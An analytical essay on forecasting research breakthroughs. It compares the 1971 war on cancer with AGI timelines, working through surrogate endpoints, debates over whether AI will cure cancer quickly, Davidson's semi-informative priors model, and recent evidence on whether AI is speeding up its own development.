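A surrogate endpoint is a result that doctors can measure early and use to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. In cancer trials it is often tumor shrinkage or progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies.

In 2008 US regulators approved bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial it had lengthened median progression-free survival by more than five months. Later trials found a smaller gain and no sign that patients lived longer, and the drug could cause serious bleeding and high blood pressure. The regulators withdrew their approval for breast cancer in 2011, by which time women had been taking the drug for more than three years.

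Tumor growth can be a misleading measure because other things also affect how long a patient lives. A drug may slow the tumor but poison the patient, or leave behind cells that grow faster once they become resistant. Survival can mislead too. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, both groups may live equally long even though the drug works.

Early measures can also make a good drug look bad. Ipilimumab kept some patients alive for years, but in its phase III trial the drug alone shrank tumors in only about 11% of patients. A company that looked only at shrinkage might have dropped it. The trial's organizers first planned to judge it mainly by how often tumors shrank, but switched to survival before seeing the results.

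Other surrogates have worked well. Trials of vaccines against the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer counted precancerous growths, because the cancer takes a decade or more to develop. Years after the vaccine's approval in 2006, national records confirmed that vaccinated women got cervical cancer less often. Many women would have died if vaccination had been delayed until that proof arrived.

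The same uncertainty surrounds ivonescimab, a closely watched cancer drug. In November 2026 a global trial found that it delayed the growth of lung cancer longer than an established drug, Keytruda, when each was given with chemotherapy. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it is still unclear whether patients live longer. There is some reason for optimism, because patients given ivonescimab had a median survival of 30.8 months in the other lung cancer trial, which also compared it with Keytruda.

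Finding a reliable surrogate takes time too. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to persuade regulators to accept bone density as a measure in trials of osteoporosis drugs. The main obstacles were institutional rather than scientific: different companies held the trial data, nobody had much incentive to pay for a measure that every competitor could then use, and the approval process was slow and opaque. More public money could plausibly have shortened the delays from all three.

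### Training people and building laboratories

When research funding rises suddenly, the money arrives before the trained researchers, as NIH director Marston warned in 1970. If their number can grow by 10% a year, it takes a little over seven years to double. Until then, a program with twice the money can buy equipment, pay its existing researchers more or hire others away from other fields.

A student who started a doctorate in the fall of 1972 because of the new cancer money would probably have finished around 1978, then spent about three years training in someone else's laboratory. By the time she could open her own, around 1981, the crash program's most generous years had passed and the real NCI budget was falling.

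There were also few specialist doctors. The American Board of Internal Medicine did not hold its first examination in medical oncology, the treatment of cancer with drugs, until 1973. A new specialist needed several years of hospital training after medical school, so a student who entered medical school that fall would have been ready in the early 1980s.

New buildings took less time. The Fred Hutchinson center in Seattle, founded in 1972, opened its building in 1975. Converting existing facilities was faster still. In October 1971 Nixon announced that the army's former biological weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, would become a cancer research center, and the NCI hired a contractor to run it in June 1972. The first three comprehensive cancer centers, in New York, Houston and Buffalo, were also existing institutions.

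A country goes through this kind of delay only once for each expansion, and can avoid some of it by raising budgets gradually, whereas the wait for patients recurs with every new treatment. A steady budget with the same total would have been better for the students of 1972 than a surge followed by a slump.

### The argument over whether AI will cure cancer quickly

The best-known case that research could go much faster is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He predicts that such systems could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years and eliminate most cancer.

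Amodei thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei expects a large supply of talent to increase their rate at least tenfold.

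He does not expect 100 years of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and scientists have to repeat some experiments one after another. He thinks trials are a smaller obstacle, since they are slow largely when drugs "barely work". He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and allows about one year for a very good drug.

The figures for relapse support part of this. A trial needs only about a tenth as many relapses to show that a drug halves the relapse rate as to show that a drug cuts it by a fifth. But the vaccines are an unusually favorable comparison, because few cancers produce results as quickly as a pandemic does. Pfizer's trial had some 43,000 participants and counted 170 infections in less than four months. Imatinib, one of the most effective cancer drugs ever made, still took about three years from its first patient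 to approval.

Amodei's prediction about cancer deaths also goes beyond the trend he bases it on. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Much of the past decline came from people smoking less, which better laboratory science would not speed up.

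In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky (2026) replies that missing data, the complexity of biology, regulation and poor incentives hold up new treatments more than a shortage of intelligence does. She also argues that research on patients can't go faster than their disease progresses. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she added that there are already more scientists than laboratories and grants can support.

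Her evidence that knowledge alone doesn't help is weaker. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, with little effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. The 73-day figure was a projection made in 2011, and more published material doesn't necessarily bring more insight. The cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, and US regulators now approve roughly twice as many new drugs a year as in the 2000s. She correctly reports that five-year survival for esophageal cancer rose only from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years, but it is one of the worst cancers and not typical.

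Javorsky is also worried about where the money goes. She compares the NCI's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on advanced AI in 2026. The comparison doesn't show that cancer research would otherwise have received the $540 billion, though she points out that biotechnology investment has been falling.

Teslo objects more specifically to Amodei's view of trials, arguing that making a drug more likely to work does not by itself shorten its trial, since investigators still have to recruit patients and follow them. Her example is osteoporosis, where a test in rats predicts very well which drugs will work. About 84% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases, yet they need 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years because fractures are rare. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, so few companies run them,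 and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

Teslo attributes the idea of a one-year trial to Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, while Amodei says only that they will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Amodei's 2024 essay does contain the one-year figure.

Amodei and Teslo are partly talking about different things. Teslo is right that a trial will be long if the drug has a small effect, even if it is almost certain to work. Amodei is right that many trials could be much shorter if AI produces drugs with very large effects, but nobody yet knows how often it will. For prevention and early cancer, a trial of even an excellent drug has to continue until people who did not take it start to fall ill.

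An AI system that could predict a drug's effects well enough to replace a trial would need a great deal of data from patients, and as Teslo points out, much of that data has to come from trials. One reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press thought that today's trial system had little bearing on a future with a century of progress packed into a decade, since better tools might change how people test drugs. That is possible, but the argument is circular for the next few years, because building those tools would still depend on trials.

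Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, most strongly with its objection to the belief that technology alone will solve the problem. Amodei told Patel that he expected AI to discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle, and he wants regulators to require less when a drug's benefit is obvious. Teslo wants more and faster early trials. She cites Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and notice to the regulator. According to her informal interviews with industry leaders, early trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. She and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints.

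### What AI had done for cancer patients by late 2026

Investors put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, but when the AI publication Transformer reviewed the field in 2026, no drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market. Several were in trials, and Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, suggested that the most closely watched could show how well the approach works. Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

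AI has been more useful for narrower tasks. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that it is very good at finding breast cancer on mammograms, because it can learn from large collections of images that radiologists have labeled. Other systems predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumor. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made drugs easier to design. It learned from decades of measurements in a shared public database, and cancer researchers have nothing comparable for tumors and patients. Alicia Zhou makes the same complaint about research on immune therapies, where each laboratory tends to keep its own data, in *AI can unlock cancer's complexities — if we build the data infrastructure first* (2026).

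The year's most promising result came from a melanoma vaccine tailored to each patient's tumor. *From Promise to Proof* (Dananberg, 2026) reports that in a phase III trial the vaccine, given with an immune therapy, reduced the risk of the cancer returning. Machine learning helps choose which of the tumor's mutations to target, so AI contributed to the result. But patients were already receiving the vaccine in trials before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and learning how much the vaccine extends their lives will take longer.

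## What would a forecast counted in effort have said in 1971?

A 1971 forecast would have depended on how the forecaster counted effort. In Davidson's AGI model, counting calendar years gives a 1% to 6% chance of a cancer cure by 1976. Counting percentage growth in total effort gives 3% to 17%, and giving every dollar an equal chance of success can give 50%. Davidson did not apply the model to cancer, so these figures only illustrate how it would have worked.

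### How the model works

The model treats research toward a goal as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a guess at that chance and lowers it as failures accumulate.

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After m failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(m + 2).

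This rule gives hard projects far too high a chance of early success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model, notes that the rule would have given the founders of AI research a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule would also have given the new National Cancer Institute a 50% chance of curing cancer in fiscal 1938, when its budget was $400,000, according to the NIH.

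Davidson keeps the imaginary results but changes the proportion of successes to failures. With one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, the chance of success on the first forecasting trial is 1 in 300. This first-trial probability, written 1/N, reflects how hard the goal looked before anyone tried. After m real failures, the chance of success on the next forecasting trial is 1/(N + m).

The forecaster also chooses the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes. A larger number means more confidence in the first guess, so failures change it less. With a first guess of 1 in N and v virtual successes, the chance after m failures is 1/(N + m/v). If the first guess is 1 in 100 and fifty years of work then fail, the chance falls to 1 in 150 with one virtual success, 1 in 600 with a tenth of one, and 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson finds the results for a tenth and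 for ten unreasonable, and mostly uses one virtual success.

The forecaster must still choose a start date and decide what counts as a trial. The start date is when failures begin to be informative, usually when serious work began. A trial could be, for example, a year of work or some amount of research.

To get the chance of success over several forecasting trials, multiply the chances of failing each one. With one virtual success, the first factor is (N + m − 1)/(N + m), the next is (N + m)/(N + m + 1), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves a simple formula for the chance of at least one success in the next n forecasting trials:

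P = n/(N − 1 + m + n)

For AGI, Davidson used N = 300 and started counting in 1956. That gives 64 failed years by 2020, with 16 more years to go until 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule, which is the same formula with N = 2, gives 20%.

### A calendar forecast for cancer

The first-trial probability matters most, and it depends largely on judgment. Davidson looked for reference classes, and the most relevant was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build. Eleven successful examples had taken a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, Davidson took N = 300 as a conservative estimate, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century. An optimistic estimate was N = 50, which gives about a 50% chance within 50 years. Mathematical conjectures suggested N = 170, but proving a theorem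 may have little in common with building AGI.

The model is meant for goals whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and for which nobody can measure how much of the work is already done. A general cure for cancer in 1971 fit that description about as well as AGI does. Halving the death rate did not, because a forecaster could approach that goal by extending the trend.

By 1971, 34 years had passed without a cure since the NCI's founding in 1937, and five remained before the bicentennial. For N = 300, the chance of a cure by 1976 is 5/(299 + 34 + 5), or 1.5%. For N = 50, it is 5/(49 + 34 + 5), or 5.7%.

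Even in the optimistic version, with N = 50, the chance of success doesn't reach 50% until 2054, 83 years after 1971. It is 11% by 1981 and 38% by 2021, the two ends of Edward David's range of ten to fifty years. If David thought success within fifty years was likely, his estimate was more optimistic than this forecast.

### Why Davidson counts percentage growth

A calendar forecast doesn't depend on the budget, so a crash program can't change it. To measure effort instead, Davidson counted each 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far, rejecting the more obvious method of counting each researcher-year equally.

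The reason comes from a common economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is above zero, and make new discoveries harder if it is below zero.

Let R be the total number of researcher-years so far. If φ is below 1, the equation implies that A is proportional to R raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R squared, so 1% more total effort raises the level of technology by 2.01%, whether the field has used a thousand researcher-years or a million.

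Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of reaching the goal. It follows that every 1% rise in total effort does too, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as likely to reach the goal as going from a million to two million.

The equation needs φ to be below 1. If it were 1 or more, the growing number of researchers in the twentieth century should have made the percentage rate of technological improvement keep rising, which did not happen. The assumption about equal chances has less support. Davidson defends it partly as a way to express ignorance, since someone who doesn't know whether a goal will take a thousand researcher-years or a million should spread the probability over the whole range.

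Counting each researcher-year equally does the opposite in a growing field. Most of the work happens in the last few decades, so the forecast assigns a large spike of probability to those decades. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort and constant failure, the forecast chance of success in the following year would be as high as ever.

### What the planned surge was worth

The percentage method requires knowing how fast research effort normally grows. Davidson used 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as it would if the forecast counted calendar years, while a faster-growing field has more forecasting trials each year.

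Effort can be measured in "ordinary years", each a 4.3% rise in the total. A doubling is worth ln 2/ln 1.043, or about 16.5 ordinary years. Because AI research was growing by about 11% a year, the same conversion reproduces the 8% probability of AGI by 2036 that Davidson gave when counting researcher-years.

The Senate's panel of consultants proposed a budget that would also have roughly doubled the NCI's cumulative funding by 1976. In 1971 dollars, the NCI had received about $2.85 billion by the end of fiscal 1971. If its annual budget had risen in equal steps to $800 million in 1976, the lower of the panel's two figures, it would have received another $2.87 billion.

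Suppose a forecaster in 1971 expected this doubling but still counted the past as 34 years. The five years to 1976 would then count as 16.5 forecasting trials instead of five, which raises the chance of a cure from 1.5% to 4.7% for N = 300, and from 5.7% to 17% for N = 50.

This calculation is too favorable to the crash program because it measures the future by effort but the past in calendar years. The NCI's annual budget had grown much faster than 4.3% a year. It stayed near half a million dollars until the end of the Second World War, jumped from $1.8 million to $14.5 million in fiscal 1948, and passed $100 million in 1961, according to the NIH. After inflation, the NCI's total spending rose about 2,500-fold between the end of fiscal 1938 and the end of fiscal 1971. That increase is equivalent to about 186 ordinary years of growth at 4.3%, and it had not produced a cure.

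The actual increase was also less than double, with total real spending rising by 81% from 1971 to 1976, equivalent to 14.1 ordinary years.

| How the forecaster counts | Failed forecasting trials by 1971 | Forecasting trials, 1972–1976 | Chance of a cure by 1976, N = 300 | Chance of a cure by 1976, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 34 | 5 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Planned doubling of effort, with the past in calendar years | 34 | 16.5 | 4.7% | 17% |
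| Planned doubling, with the past also counted by effort | 186 | 16.5 | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Actual spending throughout | 186 | 14.1 | 2.8% | 5.7% |

For N = 50, counting actual spending gives the same 5.7% as counting years. The figures match because two effects happen to cancel out. The surge increased the number of chances before 1976, and the growth of the previous three decades increased the number of failures. Total real spending grew more slowly during the war on cancer than before it, by about 13% a year from 1971 to 1976 compared with an average of 27% a year from 1938 to 1971.

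The model also gives a rough estimate of the surge's effect. Had Congress held the budget at its 1971 level after inflation, total spending would still have risen by 41% by 1976, equivalent to about eight ordinary years. The chance of a cure would have been 1.7% for N = 300 and 3.4% for N = 50. On these figures, the extra money raised the chance by between one and two and a half percentage points.

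### If every dollar had the same chance

Now suppose that each dollar, adjusted for inflation, has the same unknown chance of producing the cure. The formula is the same, except that m and n are in dollars and N − 1 becomes the total spending at which the forecaster, before any research began, would have given even odds of success.

If that sum is tiny compared with what the NCI had already spent, the formula reduces to n/(m + n). Doubling total effort then gives a 50% chance of success. This is the highest chance a doubling can give with one virtual success, and it applies only if the forecaster knows almost nothing in advance about how hard the problem is. With the actual spending, the chance is 45%.

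A forecaster who expected a cure to cost more would have been less hopeful. Yarborough remembered testimony that a cure would cost $10 billion over ten years. Someone who gave even odds of a cure by the time that sum was spent would have put the chance of one by 1976 at 15%.

The next table uses actual spending and continues to 2012, the last year in the NIH figures. By then, total real spending was about ten times what it had been in 1971.

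| Method | Chance of a cure by 1976 | Chance of a cure by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance per dollar, even odds at almost nothing | 45% | 90% |
| Equal chance per dollar, even odds at $10 billion | 15% | 67% |
| Equal chance per dollar, even odds at $100 billion | 2% | 20% |
| Percentage growth, N = 50 | 6% | 19% |
| Percentage growth, N = 300 | 3% | 10% |

### What the missed date is evidence against

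The higher the probability a forecasting method assigned to success, the more a failure counts against it. Davidson recommends spreading belief over several methods and shifting it toward those that assigned the highest probability to what happened.

Someone in 1971 might have given equal weight to the equal-chance method, the first in the table, and to percentage growth with N = 50. The probability of no cure by 1976 was 55% under the first method and 94% under the second. When 1976 passed without a cure, the weight on the equal-chance method should have fallen from 50% to about 37%, a noticeable change but hardly a refutation. By 2012 it should have been about 11%, so the decades after 1976 are much stronger evidence against the method than the missed date itself.

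The surge's failure does little to discredit the percentage method. With N = 50, the chance of success in the next ordinary year falls from 1 in 236 to 1 in 250 after the failure. The failure also doesn't help much in choosing between N = 50 and N = 300, since a cure by 1976 was unlikely under both.

This doesn't show that the percentage method is right. A method that gives every dollar an equal chance of producing a cure does just as well if the forecaster expected a cure to cost $100 billion. The evidence counts against believing both that later dollars are as likely to produce a cure as earlier ones and that the problem is fairly small. We can't tell from cancer alone which belief was wrong. The advantage of the percentage method is that the forecaster doesn't have to guess the scale of the problem in dollars, which nobody in 1971 could have done sensibly.

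### How much depends on the starting assumptions

Counting failures from a later date can raise the forecast a good deal, because it leaves out the earlier ones. The next table uses actual spending and varies only that start date.

| Failures count from | Failed ordinary years by 1971 | Chance by 1976, N = 300 | Chance by 1976, N = 50 | Calendar forecast, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 1938 | 186 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
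| End of fiscal 1947, before the first big budget increase | 124 | 3.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| End of fiscal 1955, as the NCI's chemotherapy program began | 58 | 3.8% | 12% | 7.1% |
| 1971, ignoring all earlier failures | 0 | 4.5% | 22% | 9.3% |

The last row applies to someone who thought serious work on a cure began only with the Act. With N = 50, they would have given the bicentennial target a better than one-in-five chance. With N = 300, the start date hardly matters, because a forecaster who already expects a very long search learns little from a few more decades of failure.

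The count of 186 is sensitive to how much cancer research was done before 1937. Universities, hospitals and charities were already studying cancer, but the NCI's budget leaves out their work. If that work was worth even $50 million in 1971 dollars, the NCI's first years added a little to an existing field instead of starting from almost nothing. The count then drops to about 96, and the forecast for N = 50 rises from 5.7% to nearly 9%.

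If failures are counted from 1938, changing N has less effect than one might expect, because so many failures outweigh the initial guess. N = 1,000 gives 1.2%, and even Laplace's very optimistic N = 2 gives only 7%.

The other two assumptions mostly lower the forecast. Davidson also considered half a virtual success plausible, which cuts the chance of a cure by 1976 from 5.7% to 3.2% for N = 50, and from 45% to 26% for the most hopeful equal-chance method. Davidson also tried a high alternative for the normal growth of research fields, 8.6% a year. If that rate is right, the surge was less unusual and the chance for N = 50 is 4.8%.

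### Is research really a series of repeated chances?

Taken literally, the model is wrong about how research works. It gives the highest chance of success to the first forecasting trial, when scientists know least, and every failed year lowers the chance for the next. The model counts 1970 as a failure, yet the discovery of reverse transcriptase that year should have made a later cure more likely.

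Davidson has several replies. One is to choose a later start date, leaving out the years in which success was impossible, though the chance would then jump from zero when it ought to rise gradually. Another is to divide the goal into parts, each with its own forecasting trials, and require all of them to succeed. Davidson tested this and a version in which several steps, sometimes ten or more, had to happen in sequence. Both gave a very low chance of success at first. But when they started with the same overall chance of success within a century as the simple model, their estimates came within a factor of two of that model's after 20 to 50 years.

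This agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps remain, so that after several decades all but one might be done. Cancer researchers in 1971 knew that more than one remained, because they had yet to find the genes that drive human cancer or develop drugs aimed at them. Davidson shows that such knowledge can lower a forecast sharply: with N = 2 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. For cancer, two missing parts that each had a 5.7% chance by 1976 would have a joint chance of about 0.3%.

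That multiplication makes the strong assumption that the parts are independent. Better tools in molecular biology helped researchers both find cancer genes and design drugs against them, so success with one made the other more likely. The true figure for two parts should therefore be between 0.3% and 5.7%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, made a more basic objection. The commenter doubted that a "first trial" can be clearly defined or given a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. The first attempt to cure cancer is certainly hard to identify.

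The unit matters less than this objection suggests. A forecaster can divide each year into twelve monthly trials and lower the first-trial probability to match, and the forecast will barely change. Davidson also argues that the model can be treated as a curve showing how much total effort success might take, rather than as a series of repeated chances. Other reasonable curves with the same starting beliefs should change the result by less than a factor of two, though Davidson admits that the argument is not conclusive. The forecast still depends on the judgment used to choose N. For cancer, going from N = 300 to N = 50 doubles the last forecast in the first table and more than triples the one above it that counts the past in calendar years.

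The model also only works if success is a single event, which is awkward when people disagree about what counts as a cure. Davidson concedes that the method for choosing N is too rough to reflect small changes in how the goal is defined. For cancer, changing the definition can move the date of success by more than half a century.

The percentage method's most serious weakness for a crash program is that it ignores how long the work takes. It treats 14 ordinary years of effort as equally useful whether they are spread over 14 calendar years or five. Davidson lists this omission among the method's features. If proving a cure takes five years of follow-up, the treatment would have had to reach patients by the end of 1971 to be proven by the end of 1976, so no discovery that the new money paid for could have arrived in time.

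## What does the case say about AGI forecasts counted in effort?

The war on cancer gives forecasters good reason to distrust near deadlines and to expect each extra unit of research to yield less than the last, but little reason to ignore a surge in effort. Experiments in AI are also much faster than clinical trials, and AI systems now do part of the research, though people disagree about how much.

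### How much the unit mattered in 2021

The table sets Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 beside the results for other first-trial probabilities.

| Unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 (central) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Switching from years to compute nearly quadruples the central estimate. Raising the first-trial probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the estimate in each row by at least seven. So the guess about how hard the problem is matters more than the unit, as it did for cancer. Davidson gave each unit a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, which produced an overall forecast of about 8%.

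Repeating the calendar calculation at the end of 2026, after six more years without AGI, gives a 2.6% chance for the ten years to 2036. The forecast fell while AI went from writing passable paragraphs to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluid flow. Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers have come to AGI. Davidson meant it as a starting point, to be adjusted using that evidence.

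Most forecasters have since changed their estimates a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028. A newer model by Davidson, one of several they consulted, predicts superintelligence within about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software alone.

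Other methods give later dates. METR, an organization that tests AI models, includes a simple model from February 2026 in *Notes*, its collection of informal research. In that model, AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032.

The newer forecasts still count effort, though in a different unit. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how much "effective compute" a milestone will need, meaning computation adjusted for how efficiently researchers have learned to use it. If surges in effort don't bring goals closer, that undermines these forecasts too.

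### The argument from cancer

A skeptic might argue that a surge in AI research should not make anyone expect AGI much sooner. Spending on cancer research surged in the 1970s, and the cure did not arrive on time. On this view, AGI is like a cure for cancer because it is an ambitious goal that nobody fully knows how to reach.

Spending surged, but the NCI's cumulative real spending rose by only 81% from 1971 to 1976. Forecasts for AI involve much larger increases. The next table shows how much various increases count under Davidson's percentage method, assuming that AI research grew by 11% a year through 2026.

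| Growth in total research effort after 2026 | Chance of AGI, first-trial probability 1 in 300 | Chance of AGI, first-trial probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, as for cancer in 1971–1976 | 3% | 5% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 17% |
| 100-fold | 19% | 29% |
| 1,000-fold | 26% | 38% |

An increase in effort the size of the cancer surge adds a few percentage points to the probability of AGI, so the surge's failure is weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase. The percentage method also gives fairly cautious estimates of what extra spending can achieve. In the table, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and even a thousandfold increase leaves AGI less likely than not.

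Cancer wasn't cured by the target date, but that date came from a lobbyist's slogan. The argument also assumes that the surge in cancer funding saved no time, which the record doesn't show. The record does support the narrower claim that people who launch a crash program tend to underestimate the remaining work. That is a reason to move a forecast later, whether it is counted in effort or in years.

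### Where the likeness holds

"Curing cancer" could mean several different goals, and the country reached some of them decades before others. "AGI" is similarly ambiguous. Martin and Halina observed in 2019 that researchers did not agree on how they would recognize AGI, whereas everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test explosion that they had succeeded. Davidson's definition helps, but people could still disagree about what counts as "virtually any cognitive task."

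*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Someone who follows the index and someone who follows the work tasks could already easily disagree about how far away AGI is.

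These results also recall childhood leukemia, where early success misled advocates about other cancers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that can be checked and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times, but they have no comparable way to grade a five-year business plan. If mathematics is to AI what childhood leukemia was to cancer research, AI's success there is a poor guide to how soon it will succeed at open-ended tasks.

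Cancer research is an inexact comparison for AGI because gains in one AI skill may carry over to others. Training a model to reason about mathematics often improves its other kinds of reasoning, whereas a drug that kills leukemia cells may do nothing to a lung tumor. The extent of this transfer is probably the most important thing for forecasters to know, but they can't estimate it from the history of cancer research.

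AI companies have the same motive as Mary Lasker's committee. They need investors, and an early date for AGI makes the investment look better. But Lifland and colleagues, who now give some of the earliest dates, want the industry to pause. They also have an interest in early dates, since a distant danger would not justify a pause, but they are not asking for money to build AGI.

The record of these AGI forecasts so far looks better than that of the cancer campaign, whose advocates in 1969 were wrong by more than half a century. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario *AI 2027* against events. The progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the events they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

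The dates in AGI forecasts have also been moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Target dates for cancer mostly moved later as the years passed. This difference is mildly encouraging for the AI forecasts, although the forecasters are revising their own predictions and the final date has not yet arrived.

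### Faster experiments and better measures

The largest AI training runs last three or four months by outside estimates, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. A decade has room for about thirty runs of four months each, one after another, but only two trials that measure five-year survival. A smaller experiment that needs 3,000 hours of computing on one chip takes only 30 hours on a hundred chips, if the work divides well.

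Most of the waiting in AI research comes from machines, which people can often speed up, while much of the waiting in cancer research comes from the disease. AI research still has serial bottlenecks. Companies need time to build data centers, and checking whether an AI can manage a year-long project may take a large part of a year.

AI developers can also measure progress before they reach the goal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes records of pretraining loss at OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no single number that fell as they got closer to a cure.

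The number is incomplete, however. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and developers reward success. Better models also make measurement harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to test. Early detection similarly made cancer survival rates harder to interpret.

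### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Unlike a cancer drug, an AI system can help scientists develop its successor, so progress in AI may add to the effort behind further progress. If this effect is strong, the past relationship between effort and results is a poor guide to future AI progress, and the cancer case is an even poorer one.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's loss records for 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

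But gw offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power that was already available. Progress would then look very fast for several months and slow down once the backlog ran out.

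The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, cancer research also had a burst, and anyone who extended the trend of the 1980s would have been badly disappointed.

METR has also estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. METR's estimate changed their forecast more than anything else did.

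The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist disputes that reading in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the comment points out, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its speed just once. Anthropic may have made the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

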